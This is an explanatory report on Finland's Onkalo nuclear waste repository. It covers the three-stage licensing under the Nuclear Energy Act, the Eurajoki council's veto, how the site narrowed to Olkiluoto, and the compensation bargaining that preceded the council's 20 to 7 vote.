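# Finland's decision in principle and Eurajoki's municipal veto: consent to an irreversible nuclear waste repository

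## The repository, the institutions and the three licensing steps

Onkalo, Finnish for "cave", is an underground repository for spent nuclear fuel at Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki on Finland's west coast. Spent fuel has been permanently removed from a reactor and stays highly radioactive for tens of thousands of years. On 22 October 2026, the Finnish Government granted the repository an operating licence. OKDiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026) reports a ministry statement that no other facility of this kind in the world has one. Political consent came a quarter of a century earlier, from Eurajoki's council and the Government in 2000 and from Parliament in 2001. At that point Posiva, the company behind the project, had a site, a design concept and about twenty years of preparation, but not yet the full demonstration of safety that Finnish law requires before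 construction.

### Copper, clay and rock

The fuel first cools for 20 to 50 years in water pools beside the reactors. Posiva then dries it in an encapsulation plant on the surface and seals it in canisters. Each canister has a cast-iron core that bears the load and holds the fuel in place, and a copper shell 5 centimetres thick that slows corrosion. The canisters for Olkiluoto's two older reactors are 4.75 metres long and weigh 24.5 tonnes. A lift carries them down to about 430 metres, where Posiva lowers each one into a hole in the rock and packs blocks of bentonite around it. Bentonite is a clay that swells when wet and closes the gap between the copper and the rock. The tunnel backfill and the bedrock are the remaining barriers.

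The operating licence caps the spent fuel in the repository at 6,500 tonnes of uranium (tU), which the ministry expects to fill about 3,300 canisters. Posiva plans to place at most 60 canisters a year, continuing into the 2120s, and will then seal the repository. The licence runs only to the end of 2070, so the work will need at least one more licence.

Final disposal, the Finnish term, means placing waste in bedrock with the intention that it stays there permanently and needs no later care, though it could physically be removed. When the Finnish Government approved the project in *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2000), it noted that Posiva's design made it technically feasible to bring canisters back to the surface in every phase. It also required Posiva to submit plans for reopening the repository, with an up-to-date cost estimate, before any construction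 licence. Provision for retrieval, however, must not weaken long-term safety.

The irreversibility comes more from what happens after closure. The *Nuclear Energy Act* (1987), which Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment publishes in English with amendments up to 2020, requires planners to design disposal so that long-term safety does not depend on surveillance of the site. The power companies' responsibility ends, and the State takes ownership of the waste, once the regulator confirms that the waste is permanently in place and the companies have paid the State a lump sum for monitoring and control. The Act no longer counts a closed repository as a "nuclear facility" once the regulator has approved it as permanent. The State may still monitor the site and intervene if necessary. People a few centuries from now would need a reason to look for the fuel and would have to pay for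 the excavation themselves. If the barriers had already failed, digging up the canisters would not recover whatever had escaped into the groundwater.

### Who holds which power

Since a 1994 amendment, the Nuclear Energy Act has required that nuclear waste from Finnish reactors be handled, stored and disposed of in Finland, with narrow exceptions such as research samples. This rules out export as an alternative to a domestic repository. The Act also bans imports of foreign nuclear waste.

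- **Posiva** applies for each permit, then builds and runs the repository. It has no authority to begin any stage on its own.
- **TVO** (Teollisuuden Voima) and **Fortum**, the power companies that run the Olkiluoto and Loviisa nuclear plants, founded Posiva in 1995 and own it. They bear the legal responsibility for their waste and its whole cost, and they pay into a State fund for that purpose.
- **The ministry responsible**, now the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment and in 2000 the Ministry of Trade and Industry, collects the statements, holds the public hearing and drafts the decisions. It does not take the main ones.
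- **The Government** takes the decision in principle and grants the construction and operating licences.
- **STUK**, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority, reviews the applicant's evidence on safety, proposes licence conditions and may halt operations that it suspects of posing an immediate danger.
- **The Eurajoki municipal council** can prevent a decision in principle by not supporting the project.
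- **Parliament** can overturn a favourable decision in principle or leave it in force, and can do nothing in between.

The council, the Government and Parliament may weigh jobs, energy policy or public feeling. STUK, by contrast, judges whether the facility is safe enough, and it bases that judgement on the safety case.

### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a facility is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers also write safety cases for reactors, but a reactor has operators who notice if a pump fails, and STUK can order a repair or a shutdown. The Act also requires periodic reassessment of overall safety, every 10 years for most nuclear facilities and every 15 for large-scale waste disposal. A sealed repository no longer counts as a nuclear facility, and none of these safeguards carry over to it. Its safety case must therefore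 cover, before closure, the problems that later inspections would have caught.

According to STUK's December 2025 press release *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* ("Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel can begin once it is known to be safe"), long-term safety means safety for at least tens of thousands of years. Nobody can run a trial of that length. Posiva can test copper and clay for years and study the rock at Olkiluoto in detail, but it must infer from the results how the whole system will change.

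The Government's decision of 2000 listed what Posiva's reasoning had to cover. Posiva had to show how the canisters and backfill would perform in the conditions found at depth, including salty groundwater and heat from the fuel. It had to consider every chemical and physical process that might affect safety, and the interactions between them. It also had to demonstrate that no radioactive substances would travel through the rock in a way that harmed people, property or the environment, including the sea.

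The central demand was that long-term safety rest on several barriers, so that a deficiency in one of them, or a foreseeable geological change, does not put the whole repository at risk. Posiva must therefore show both that copper corrodes slowly and that the clay and the rock will still hold back what leaks out if a canister fails early, for example because of a bad weld. Jaakko Leino, who heads nuclear waste regulation at STUK, made the same point in the statement carried by Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026): safety depends on the canister, the bentonite and the bedrock together, not on a single structure or material.

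The Act requires that, after disposal, the waste not cause exposure above the level considered acceptable *at the time of disposal*. People living ten thousand years from now are therefore protected to present-day standards, since it is hard to see how a law could promise them whatever protection they might themselves want.

### From application to ratification

The 1987 Act divides permission into a decision in principle, a construction licence and an operating licence, and an applicant can seek each one only after obtaining the one before. The legal scholar Sirja-Leena Penttinen, who surveys the whole regime in *Nuclear Energy in Finland* (2025), describes the first stage as political and the two licences as technical and administrative. This is right about the emphasis of each stage, although the Government decides at all three. Parliament passed a successor to the Act in June 2026, as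 part of what the ministry's plan for a *Government Decree on Nuclear Facilities* (2026) presents as a complete overhaul.

Section 11 requires a decision in principle for nuclear facilities "of considerable general significance", a class that includes reactors above 50 megawatts of thermal power and, expressly, nuclear waste disposal facilities. For these, the Government must find that construction is in the overall interest of society. (The ministry's English text has "overall good of society" and the translation of the 2000 decision has "overall interest", but the Finnish test is the same.) According to Penttinen, the concept was new to Finnish legislation in 1987. The Act does not define it beyond requiring the Government to take the various effects of nuclear energy into account.

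Section 12 covers the application, which the applicant submits to the Government. An accompanying decree requires it to include, among other things, an environmental impact assessment, a description of the site, the facility's operating and safety principles, a financing plan and an explanation of why the country needs the facility. It need not include a finished design. Penttinen explains that a reactor company may not yet have invited bids from suppliers and may still be choosing between sites. The ministry must then obtain a preliminary safety assessment from STUK and statements from the Ministry of the Environment, the council of the intended host municipality and the neighbouring municipalities.

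**Section 13** governs the public hearing. Before the decision, the applicant publishes an overall report, checked by the ministry, on the project, its environmental effects and its safety. Posiva's report went to every household in Eurajoki and the surrounding municipalities. Residents, nearby municipalities, public authorities and anyone else may respond in writing, and the ministry must hold a public event in the host municipality. The Government receives all these opinions before it decides, but has no duty to follow them.

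STUK's preliminary safety assessment is deliberately limited. According to its guidance, *Before construction of nuclear facility*, the application describes the safety systems only in principle, nobody examines the technology in detail at this stage, and the decision is partly political. STUK assesses whether the project can meet the legal requirements and leaves until later the question of whether a particular design does.

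**Section 14** governs the decision itself. The Government must first establish that the host municipality has supported the facility in its statement and that no facts have come to light indicating that the prerequisites for building it safely are insufficient. If both conditions are met, it weighs the benefits against the drawbacks, paying particular attention to the country's energy supply, the suitability of the site and its environmental effects, and the arrangements for nuclear fuel and waste.

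Under the safety condition, the Government has to find only that nothing has emerged to suggest the facility could not be safe, not that it will be safe. It applied this test to Posiva in December 2000. For the later licences, the applicant's plans, and then the facility itself, must be shown to meet the safety requirements. Section 14a, which was added in 2015 after Posiva's project was approved, obliges the Government to attach the conditions needed to secure safety and to consider STUK's proposals.

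No one can appeal against a decision in principle. Penttinen connects this to the decision being an exercise of policy discretion. Under the Act, Parliament checks the decision instead of a court.

Under Section 15, a favourable decision goes to Parliament without delay. Parliament may reverse it or let it stand, but may not amend it or add conditions. Parliament ratified the Olkiluoto decision on 18 May 2001, according to *Stepwise Decision Making in Finland for the Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, a report by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). By Penttinen's count, Parliament has used this power to reject one proposal for additional nuclear power and has approved four since it acquired the role in practice in 1992.

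Only favourable decisions go to Parliament, however. If the municipality withholds support or the Government decides against the project, Parliament has nothing to ratify, and members who still wanted the facility would have to change the Act.

Section 15 is also meant to protect the vote from sunk costs. Until Parliament has decided, the applicant may not take steps whose economic weight might limit the freedom of Parliament and the Government to choose. The decree lists these steps, which include signing binding contracts for the facility or its main parts and excavating substantial underground spaces. Afterwards, the applicant may continue preparing but may not yet build. The decision allowed Posiva to proceed to underground research facilities and a detailed study of the site.

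### The two licences

Section 18 allows a construction licence only if Parliament has left a decision in principle in force and all the conditions in section 19 are met. Under section 19, the plans must meet the Act's safety requirements, the location must suit the planned operations, and the applicant must have the expertise, money and waste arrangements to complete the project. The applicant must also control the site, and a local detailed plan must have reserved it for a nuclear facility.

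The operating licence under section 20 concerns the facility as built. The facility and its operation must meet the safety requirements, and the operating staff and organisation must be competent. Even with a licence, the operator cannot start until STUK confirms that the facility satisfies the requirements and the ministry confirms that the money for waste management is in place. For this reason, no spent fuel has yet gone underground under the licence of October 2026. Finanzen.at's *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager* (2026) reported the day after the licence was granted that STUK's final inspection was still to come and that Posiva had no exact start date.

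Before either licence, the ministry must invite written opinions from the public, and the authorities must ask STUK for a statement. The Act does not explicitly require STUK to be in favour, but safety is a condition of the licence, and the bodies concerned treat STUK's verdict as decisive. STUK stated in a December 2025 release that the Government can grant the operating licence only if STUK's statement supports it. The ministry (TEM, 2026) likewise called STUK's favourable statement a prerequisite when it arrived on 4 August 2026. In effect, STUK has a veto over the later stages but no comparable veto over the decision in principle.

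The Government can still refuse on other grounds. Both licences require compliance with the Act's general principles, including the overall interest of society, and in its decision of 2000 the Government told Posiva to expect that question to come up again. The decision in principle gave Posiva no right to compensation if the Government later refused a construction licence. Once the facility exists, however, section 27 entitles an applicant that is refused an operating licence to reasonable compensation for its direct construction costs, unless the refusal is based on safety or on certain failings by the applicant. The Government would therefore have to compensate Posiva if it judged the finished repository safe but refused the licence because it no longer wanted the facility.

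### The municipal veto

Under section 14, the Government may not make a favourable decision until it has ascertained that the municipality has "expressed its support for the construction of the nuclear facility". Penttinen calls this an absolute prerequisite and links it to the right of municipal self-determination. The requirement is usually called a veto, and the US Department of Energy's waste-management website CURIE describes Finnish host municipalities as having "veto power" over the choice of site. The word does not appear in section 14, and the municipality has no right to strike down a decision the Government has made.

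Under section 14, a council that does nothing stops the proposal, whereas the holder of an ordinary veto would let it through by doing nothing. Silence is not an expression of support, and on a plain reading neither is a statement that lists advantages and drawbacks without taking a side. The council does not have to show that the site is unsafe or give the Government reasons it finds convincing. Only the host municipality has this power. The ministry must ask neighbouring municipalities for their views, but their objections are not binding, however close to the site their residents live. The Act does not call for a local referendum; the statement comes from the council.

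The municipality does not have this power over the later licences. Sections 18 to 20 set out long lists of conditions for construction and operation, and municipal support is not among them. Nor did the drafters treat it as an implied condition, since they stated it explicitly for uranium mines and mills. Under section 21, as amended in 2011, the Government may license a mine or mill only if the municipality concerned has supported granting the licence itself. For a repository, the Act requires municipal support only for the decision in principle, and it has no procedure by which a council can later withdraw that support.

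At the construction stage, a council that had turned against the project might still try to delay it indirectly, through zoning. Section 19 of the Nuclear Energy Act requires a local detailed plan with a site reserved for the facility, and municipalities take part in drawing up such plans. Planning law, to which the Act refers, determines whether a council could lawfully hold up the zoning for that reason alone. This option exists only until the plan is in place, and section 20 contains no similar requirement for operation.

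Otherwise the municipality is heard like everyone else. Posiva applied for its operating licence on 30 December 2021, and in 2022 the ministry invited organisations, authorities and citizens to submit statements and opinions. Eurajoki could have objected then, and the Government would have had to take note of the objection but could still have granted the licence.

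## How the search narrowed from the whole country to Olkiluoto, 1983 to 1999

Only the host municipality has a veto, so Posiva's choice of site also determined which municipality could block the repository. TVO began the search in 1983, when the Government gave the power companies a timetable for dealing with their spent fuel. Posiva applied for a decision in principle for Olkiluoto, in Eurajoki, on 26 May 1999.

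### A fallback with a deadline

In 1983 the Government preferred to have spent fuel reprocessed to recover reusable uranium and plutonium, and hoped the fuel would leave the country permanently, according to Nurmi, Kojo and Litmanen (2012), in *Identifying remaining socio-technical challenges at the national level*. A Finnish repository was its second choice. Imatran Voima (IVO), the state-owned company that later became Fortum, had been shipping spent fuel from its Loviisa plant to the Soviet Union since 1981. TVO had nowhere to send its fuel. It had negotiated for a reprocessing contract in the 1970s but found the price too high and the other terms too strict. The Government therefore required the companies to prepare for disposal in Finland in case they needed it.

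Ruokola (2000) gives the dates in *Posiva's application for a Decision in Principle concerning a disposal facility*, a volume that contains STUK's preliminary safety assessment and a joint report by ten outside experts. The companies had to report progress in 1985 and 1992, be ready to choose a site by the end of 2000 and to apply for a construction licence by the end of 2010, and be able to start disposal from 2020. (Posiva's web page *Selecting the Site* gives 2022 for the start of disposal.) Posiva's Erkki Palonen (2016), in *Spent Nuclear Fuel Management and Disposal in Finland*, quotes the target for 2000, by which time the companies were to have chosen and studied "a suitable disposal site" so that a repository could be built "if required". He treats that wording as the start of the whole siting programme. The target required only a suitable site, not the best one, and did not commit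 anyone to building a repository.

TVO divided the work up to 2000 into screening until 1985, preliminary investigations until 1992, and detailed investigations after that. At the end of each phase, it had to drop areas based on the evidence it had by then. TVO and later Posiva also had to report on their work, and published summaries in 1985, 1992 and 1996. STUK reviewed each summary, and a team assembled by the International Atomic Energy Agency assessed the programme in 1993. None of the reviewers questioned whether the programme should continue.

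The deadline probably helped because it was far away and easy to accept. Governments could keep it in place for seventeen years without telling any municipality that it would get the waste. Palonen lists among Posiva's lessons that finding potentially suitable sites was slower and harder than the planners had expected. The companies still met the date for choosing one, but later dates slipped, and in 2003 the ministry moved the deadline for the construction licence application to 2012.

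The municipal veto came later than the timetable. CURIE describes it as part of the 1983 process, but Nurmi and colleagues place it in the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987. If the veto dates from 1987, TVO screened the whole country before any council could block a repository, and picked its first areas for drilling in the year the Act passed.

### From 327 blocks to four sites

TVO treated the Finnish bedrock as large, fairly intact blocks separated by crush zones, which are bands of broken rock. Groundwater moves more easily along these zones, and any appreciable future bedrock movement would probably concentrate there. TVO planned to find the blocks on maps and satellite images, discard the unpromising ones, and look inside the rest for smaller areas to drill. *Summary report of the experiences from TVO's site investigations* (Öhberg, Saksa and colleagues, 1994) gives the count at each step.

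| Basis for the selection | What remained |
|---|---|
| Satellite images, geological and geophysical maps | 327 blocks of 100–200 km² |
| Population, transport links, nature reserves, groundwater basins, land-use plans | 162 blocks |
| Closer study of satellite images, with checks in the field | 61 blocks |
| Aerial photographs and topographic maps of the remaining blocks | 134 areas of 5–10 km² |
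| Field geology, population, land ownership, transport | 101 areas |
| Review by the authorities, 1986 | 85 areas |
| Geological variety and environmental factors, 1987 | 5 areas |
| Results of the preliminary investigations, 1992 | 3 areas |

The number rises from 61 to 134 because the unit changes: one block could hold several areas small enough to investigate.

TVO's geological criteria favoured gentle terrain because slopes drive groundwater through the rock. It wanted common rock types, since nobody is likely to drill or mine there for ore in a thousand years' time. It also wanted homogeneous bedrock that was visible at the surface, so that geologists could describe it simply and predict what lay deeper.

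The second step removed half the blocks for reasons such as population and land use, before anyone had studied their geology closely. The 16 areas dropped in the authorities' review included some planned nature reserves. Ruokola reports that local attitudes and land ownership also counted heavily in the choice of sites for investigation, because the work depended on them.

The five areas selected in 1987 were Romuvaara, Kivetty, Veitsivaara, Syyry and Olkiluoto. The authorities had recommended that the areas differ geologically, and TVO chose different granitic rock types. It planned about three years of work at each site, in four stages: surface surveys; a borehole 1,000 metres deep; further boreholes and a groundwater monitoring network; and supplementary water studies. It could abandon a site at any point.

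Öhberg and colleagues describe a separate geological study of Olkiluoto, which held "a special position in the programme" partly because the fuel would have such a short distance to travel. They count the island among the five sites chosen from the 85, but it isn't clear that it went through the same elimination as the others. By the end of 1992 TVO had dropped Veitsivaara and Syyry, which left Romuvaara in Kuhmo, Kivetty in Äänekoski, and Olkiluoto.

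Hästholmen, the island in Loviisa where IVO ran its reactors, was not yet on the list in May 1994 and became the fourth site later in the decade. So two of the four finalists came through the ordinary nationwide screening, while the other two were beside the country's nuclear power plants.

### What the 1994 ban changed

Until 1994, a municipality where test drilling was under way could reasonably ask why Finland needed a repository. Government policy gave priority to foreign solutions, and IVO was still sending its spent fuel to Russia. TVO's programme covered only its own two reactors, which it then estimated would produce 1,840 tonnes of spent fuel over 40 years.

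The ban on exporting nuclear waste ended IVO's shipments abroad in December 1996, and by then Posiva was looking for one site for both companies' fuel. The question for the candidate municipalities was now which of them would take it, though anyone could still object that the fuel should stay in storage for longer. If Eurajoki agreed, it would take Loviisa's fuel, which would probably arrive by sea, as well as the local plant's. The preliminary design for Olkiluoto in the 1999 application was for fuel containing 4,000 tonnes of uranium.

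The ban on imports, by contrast, let a council consider a Finnish repository without also consenting to an international one. Kojo and Oksa (2014), in *The Second Repository for Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel in Finland*, describe national responsibility as a principle under which a country deals with the waste from its own reactors and may refuse everyone else's. The ban was an ordinary statute that a later Parliament could amend, but it was a much firmer assurance than a promise from the company.

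### Local resistance and the environmental assessment

Opinion in the four municipalities split according to whether they already had a nuclear plant. Nuclear Engineering International reported that acceptance was highest in Eurajoki and Loviisa and markedly lower in Äänekoski and Kuhmo. Palonen, of Posiva, likewise describes attitudes as most defensive in the communities without experience of nuclear facilities. Social scientists at the University of Jyväskylä were studying the dispute in the early 1990s, and the State's nuclear waste research programme began to fund more social science partly because residents disagreed about site selection.

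Posiva applied for Olkiluoto alone, so the opponents in Kuhmo and Äänekoski never got a binding vote. They could influence the choice only by lowering their municipality's standing in Posiva's comparison. It is hard to say how much their resistance mattered, because the two reluctant municipalities were also the two inland ones, and STUK's outside experts thought that the cost and the non-nuclear environmental effects of transport clearly favoured the coast. Posiva might have passed over Kuhmo and Äänekoski even if their residents had been willing.

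The comparison took place within an environmental impact assessment, which Finnish law requires for projects likely to do considerable environmental harm. Palonen dates the assessment from 1997 to 1999, while Nurmi and colleagues date the formal procedure to 1998 and 1999, after Posiva had held public meetings. The assessment covered ways of managing spent fuel, designs for geological disposal, disposal compared with continued storage, and finally the four sites. In August 1999, STUK gave its opinion that disposal in bedrock involved the fewest uncertainties in Finnish conditions.

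Residents could raise matters for the assessment to cover. Before considering the application, the Government held hearings on whether the assessment was complete and whether it addressed the points people had raised. Posiva assessed social impact by people's fears and feelings as well as by the likely effect on local businesses. However, the procedure ended in a report and gave nobody the power to refuse the repository.

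Researchers' accounts of this influence are not very encouraging. The State's research programme for 1997 to 2001 focused its social science on observing the assessment, and 31 of the 111 social science publications on nuclear waste that Nurmi and colleagues reviewed came out in 1999 alone. The programme's planners had also seen a need for regular communication between residents and the authorities, so that officials heard local concerns and people could form a considered view, but they concluded that the programme could not fund it. The separate public hearing on the decision in principle did not fill this gap. Nurmi and colleagues describe it as a formal session where participants may state an opinion but not debate, and where the applicant replies months later. When Posiva went through the assessment and the hearing again in 2008 and 2009, few people came, and some complained that their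 questions had not received proper answers.

Posiva's case that all four sites were safe rested on TILA-99, a long-term safety assessment that the Technical Research Centre of Finland had prepared for it. STUK's experts said the document was clear to specialists, but they found the safety reports as a whole not particularly accessible to the public, "who need to be convinced of the arguments", and suggested a further report for that audience. Residents of Kuhmo or Eurajoki could tell Posiva that they were worried, but they would have struggled to show that a particular assumption in the assessment was wrong. The general level of acceptance in a municipality seems to have affected the outcome more than any argument made at a meeting.

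### Posiva's reasons for Olkiluoto

According to TILA-99, a repository at any of the four sites would meet the long-term safety requirements with a considerable margin. Palonen says TILA-99 offered no objective way to rank the sites by long-term performance, so Posiva used other criteria to choose among them.

Local acceptance was the factor that varied most between the sites, and it narrowed the field to Eurajoki and Loviisa. Posiva says it preferred Olkiluoto, in Eurajoki, because a larger area was reserved for the repository there and more of the spent fuel was already on the island. Olkiluoto's reactors would also produce most of the future fuel, and the island had roads, services and a workforce built around a power plant. *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (Kojo 2008) describes the municipality's negotiations with TVO and Posiva over compensation in the same years.

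STUK accepted the reasoning. It found no geological factor in favour of another site and cited Olkiluoto's short transport distances, access by sea and existing infrastructure as grounds for concentrating further research there. Shorter transport mattered more for cost and convenience than for radiation safety. In its own study, Posiva estimated that ordinary traffic accidents posed a greater risk than radiation, although in the worst cases it examined, people near a damaged container might need temporary protection.

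### Whether a suitable site is enough

STUK's assessment states that Posiva based its choice "mainly on other than geological factors". This sounds like a serious admission because the rock is the repository's last barrier, and critics can fairly ask why Finland did not look for the best rock it had.

Posiva replies that it was not required to find the best site. The 1983 target was to find a suitable one, and the Government's 1999 safety rules required only that the geology be favourable as a whole and that the area have no substantially adverse feature. Palonen says there was no requirement to find "the best location in Finland".

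STUK's ten experts argued more convincingly that the best site may not have been identifiable. Conditions varied so much within each site that the differences between the four were hard to detect. The bentonite around the canisters also lets so little water through that the performance of the engineered barriers depends only weakly on how water moves in the surrounding rock. The experts knew of no clear reason to prefer the salty groundwater at the two coastal sites to the fresh groundwater inland. Searching for the best rock also ignores the veto, since a site with better rock cannot be used if its municipality refuses.

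The weak part of the reply is its evidence that the four sites were equivalent. TILA-99 modelled a single canister and often used one value for properties that varied widely within a site. Its geological data were generally representative of all four sites rather than specific to Olkiluoto. An assessment like this tends to find that sites are alike. Its result is good evidence that the concept could work in ordinary Finnish bedrock, but it does little to show that the choice between the four sites made no difference.

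The experts did see differences among the four sites. They listed Olkiluoto's advantages as low groundwater flow, oxygen-poor chemistry that slows the release of many radioactive substances, the sea's dilution of any leak, and local acceptance. They listed its disadvantages as high horizontal stresses, relatively weak rock, salty water that might affect the clay, an uncertain future for the groundwater system, and the most complex water chemistry of the four. The complex chemistry fits poorly with TVO's original preference for bedrock that was easy to describe and predict. STUK judged that the clay would not deteriorate substantially until the water was a couple of times saltier than at the planned depth, but salinity rises quickly further down, so Posiva could not simply dig deeper if it met bad rock.

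Whether a site is sufficient also depends on how much waste it has to hold. The experts were not sure that fuel from additional reactors would fit at Olkiluoto, because canisters must be kept a certain distance from major fractures. They asked what Posiva would do if the usable rock ran out, and wanted an explanation before it chose where to put its shaft or access tunnel.

The experts judged Olkiluoto "likely to be a workable site", which fairly describes what anyone knew in 1999. The suitable-site standard is defensible if someone later checks that the site is suitable and can still reject it. Posiva had named Hästholmen as its second choice in case Olkiluoto proved impractical, though the experts doubted that geology gave a ready basis for that preference either. They also thought that Posiva could learn little more about the rock from the surface and would have to go underground.

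## How Eurajoki moved from a ban to a 20 to 7 vote in favour, 1994 to 2000

Posiva needed the support of Eurajoki's council before it could go underground at Olkiluoto, and the council had opposed a repository for two decades. *The Future of Consent Based Siting* (Kojo, 2013) reports that in 1973 the council approved TVO's nuclear power plant on condition that spent fuel would not go into Eurajoki's bedrock. TVO could easily accept this because it planned to have the fuel reprocessed abroad. In 1980 TVO also promised in writing not to dispose of spent fuel in the Olkiluoto area, under some pressure according to *Community Divided* (Kari, Kojo and Litmanen, 2010).

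### The end of the ban

The undertaking became inconvenient once reprocessing proved too expensive. In 1987 TVO wrote to the municipality that it would study the bedrock at Olkiluoto, among other places. Kari and colleagues confirm that the island had reached TVO's list as an exception to the nationwide screening. The municipal board noted the letter and took no position. Legally, TVO needed only the landowner's permission to investigate, so Eurajoki became a candidate without volunteering.

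The council's Municipal Report still contained a sentence forbidding disposal in the municipality. In 1993, while TVO was deciding which sites to keep, local opponents tried to strengthen that sentence and at first succeeded. The council voted to act so that "no final disposal of high-level nuclear waste take place in Eurajoki municipality". The local group of the centre-right National Coalition Party instead proposed that the municipality and TVO immediately set up a joint body to calculate what a repository would be worth to Eurajoki. It described disposal as a high-tech industry with no negative impacts.

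In December 1994 the council voted again and removed the sentence. Kojo records the vote but gives no count. The municipality was now neutral, as it no longer forbade a repository but had not yet agreed to one.

The most obvious change between the two votes was the 1994 ban on exporting and importing nuclear waste. Kojo thinks the new legal duty to dispose of the fuel in Finland was especially important because the country is so law-minded.

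The council was also worried about money. Between 1984 and 1990 TVO had paid the municipality €18.5 million in tax, about a third of Eurajoki's total tax revenue. Much of this came from a tax on presumed business income, which the State replaced in the early 1990s with a property tax based on the value of the plant. The municipality's finances suffered. Councillors had come to understand that the companies might build the repository in a neighbouring municipality, only some hundred metres from the Olkiluoto site, and pay their property tax there. The neighbouring council could have vetoed this, but a councillor who expected it to happen would have seen little point in refusing, since Eurajoki would lose the revenue and still live beside the waste.

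TVO wanted to settle the matter partly because Parliament had rejected an application for a new reactor in September 1993. One of the main arguments against the reactor was that the companies had no solution for their spent fuel. In August 1995 TVO and the municipality signed a cooperation agreement. TVO promised to take the municipality's interests into account and to compensate it for the proven costs of its activities there. The municipality promised to be objective in decisions affecting TVO, and to make them with sufficient expertise and without delay.

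### The Vuojoki working party

Posiva's managing director raised the question of a site with the municipality in 1996. The bargaining that followed concerned an old people's home, which the municipality had run in the Vuojoki Mansion since 1936. In April 1997 the municipality had no plan to replace the home. By August its representatives were discussing a new building with TVO, under the agenda item for nuclear waste management. Kojo infers that the idea of using the mansion in the bargaining arose between April and August.

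The municipality and the companies set up the Vuojoki working party on 22 January 1998, and it met 21 times up to 24 January 2000, the day of the council's vote. Its nine original members were the municipal manager, four local politicians, and two representatives each from TVO and Posiva, including Posiva's managing director. The municipal accountant, the chair of the council and TVO's managing director joined later. Formally the working party only prepared matters for the municipal board and council, but Kojo shows that the two sides did their most intensive bargaining there.

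Researchers could not see its minutes until the Supreme Administrative Court ruled on access. Kojo's study dates the ruling to June 2006, but the abstract of his earlier *Local negotiation on compensation* gives May. The minutes are condensed and omit the sub-groups' work and the TVO board's discussions. They are a good guide to what each side asked for and when, but less so to what its members said to each other.

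At their second meeting the members agreed to tell outsiders only that the party existed and was considering uses for the mansion. That was a fair description until August 1998, when the municipality's members met without the companies and decided to seek compensation. They asked the council groups of the Social Democrats, the Centre Party and the National Coalition Party for a mandate. They wanted the companies to pay for a new old people's home and to make a moderate payment for 2000 to 2010, when Posiva would still be planning the repository and would pay no property tax on it. In September they added the cost of renovating the mansion to their demands.

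In December 1998 the council adopted a long-term strategy, the Olkiluoto Vision, which favoured both a new reactor and a repository. It thus signalled its answer before the first negotiation over compensation, on 15 January 1999. Competition from other municipalities helps explain what looks like a poor bargaining tactic. Loviisa was now a candidate too, and supporters of the repository in Eurajoki feared that Posiva would send the waste elsewhere, or that the fuel would stay in the pools at Olkiluoto and yield no extra tax. They also feared that the Government might choose a site itself, leaving the four candidate municipalities with little to negotiate. Kojo doubts that this last danger was real and treats it mainly as an argument used to win over hesitant councillors.

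### Tax appeals and a deleted argument

In early 1999 TVO appealed against the property tax it had paid on its nuclear plant for 1993. If TVO won, the municipality would have to refund money to the company it was asking for compensation. TVO's managing director argued that the board and management might have been held responsible if they had not appealed. On 26 February he attended the working party for the first time, and its members agreed to deal with the tax dispute too.

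In March the municipality also drafted proposals to the State about the property tax on the repository, including one to exclude this income from the system that evens out tax revenue between municipalities. It wanted the State to deal with these before the council gave its statement on the repository. TVO and Posiva objected strongly. They said that they could not influence the outcome and that the proposals might delay the application and have unexpected political consequences. The parties paused for two weeks. The municipality then adjusted some details and sent its proposals to the ministry at the end of the month.

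In the draft, the municipality had justified a higher property tax partly by the increased safety risks of final disposal. After the companies commented, the final text left that argument out. Kojo regards this as an important gain for the industry, because a safety warning from the intended host would have affected public discussion of the repository. The deletion shows that the companies changed what the municipality told the State about risk, at a time when residents could not read the minutes. It doesn't prove that the negotiators thought the repository dangerous, because a municipality seeking a higher tax has reason to use any argument that supports it.

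The council approved the Vuojoki Agreement by 20 votes to 7 on 3 May 1999, on the condition that Posiva consider Eurajoki the only site for the repository. Posiva signed the agreement on 26 May and applied to the Government the same day for Olkiluoto alone.

In December 1999 the Supreme Administrative Court rejected the municipality's appeal in the dispute over the 1993 tax, and TVO then challenged the tax for 1994. As a result, the municipality would owe TVO €1.19 million in March 2001, which it would struggle to pay. It demanded compensation of the same amount and let TVO choose how to provide it, but insisted on a deal before the council met on 24 January 2000 to decide its statement. TVO agreed to several payments and a cheap loan. It refused to sign an umbrella agreement or link the payments to the tax, arguing that a company could not compensate a municipality for taxes required by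 law. The parties therefore made separate agreements. Kari and colleagues describe the demand for tax compensation as a precondition for the council's support that the council's statement did not mention.

### What the municipality received

Kojo's figures for the whole package, converted into euros, are as follows.

| Item | € million | Terms and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Posiva's loan to the municipality | 6.39 + 0.5 | For a new old people's home. The municipality repaid it from the rent that Posiva paid for the mansion. The extra 0.5 helped to offset the 1993 tax refund. |
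| TVO's loan to the ice stadium company | 0.5 | A shareholder loan, which offset the rest of the 1993 refund. |
| TVO's purchase of water areas at Olkiluoto and Orjasaari | 0.84 | Offset most of the 1994 refund. |
| Payments into the Eurajoki Business Development Fund | 0.25 | €50,000 a year for five years, also to offset the 1994 refund. |
| TVO's loan to the municipality | 2.35 | For its cash shortage, at three-quarters of the Euribor interbank rate. |

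The total of about €10.8 million overstates the benefit, because €9.7 million of it was loans. The direct payments came to €1.09 million, and TVO received some water areas in return for most of that. The largest real transfer was Posiva's rent, since it paid off the loan for the new home. The working party had not thought the mansion useful as office space, so it is reasonable to see the rent mainly as compensation in another form. TVO's contribution largely returned money that it had won back through the courts.

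Kojo calls the municipality's demands moderate and takes this as a sign that its negotiators were unsure how strong their position was against the industry and the other candidates. Later, TVO and Posiva put another €150,000 into the business fund for 2005 to 2009, and Posiva paid about €2.6 million of the €4.3 million cost of restoring the mansion, which reopened in 2005 as a centre for business, tourism and culture.

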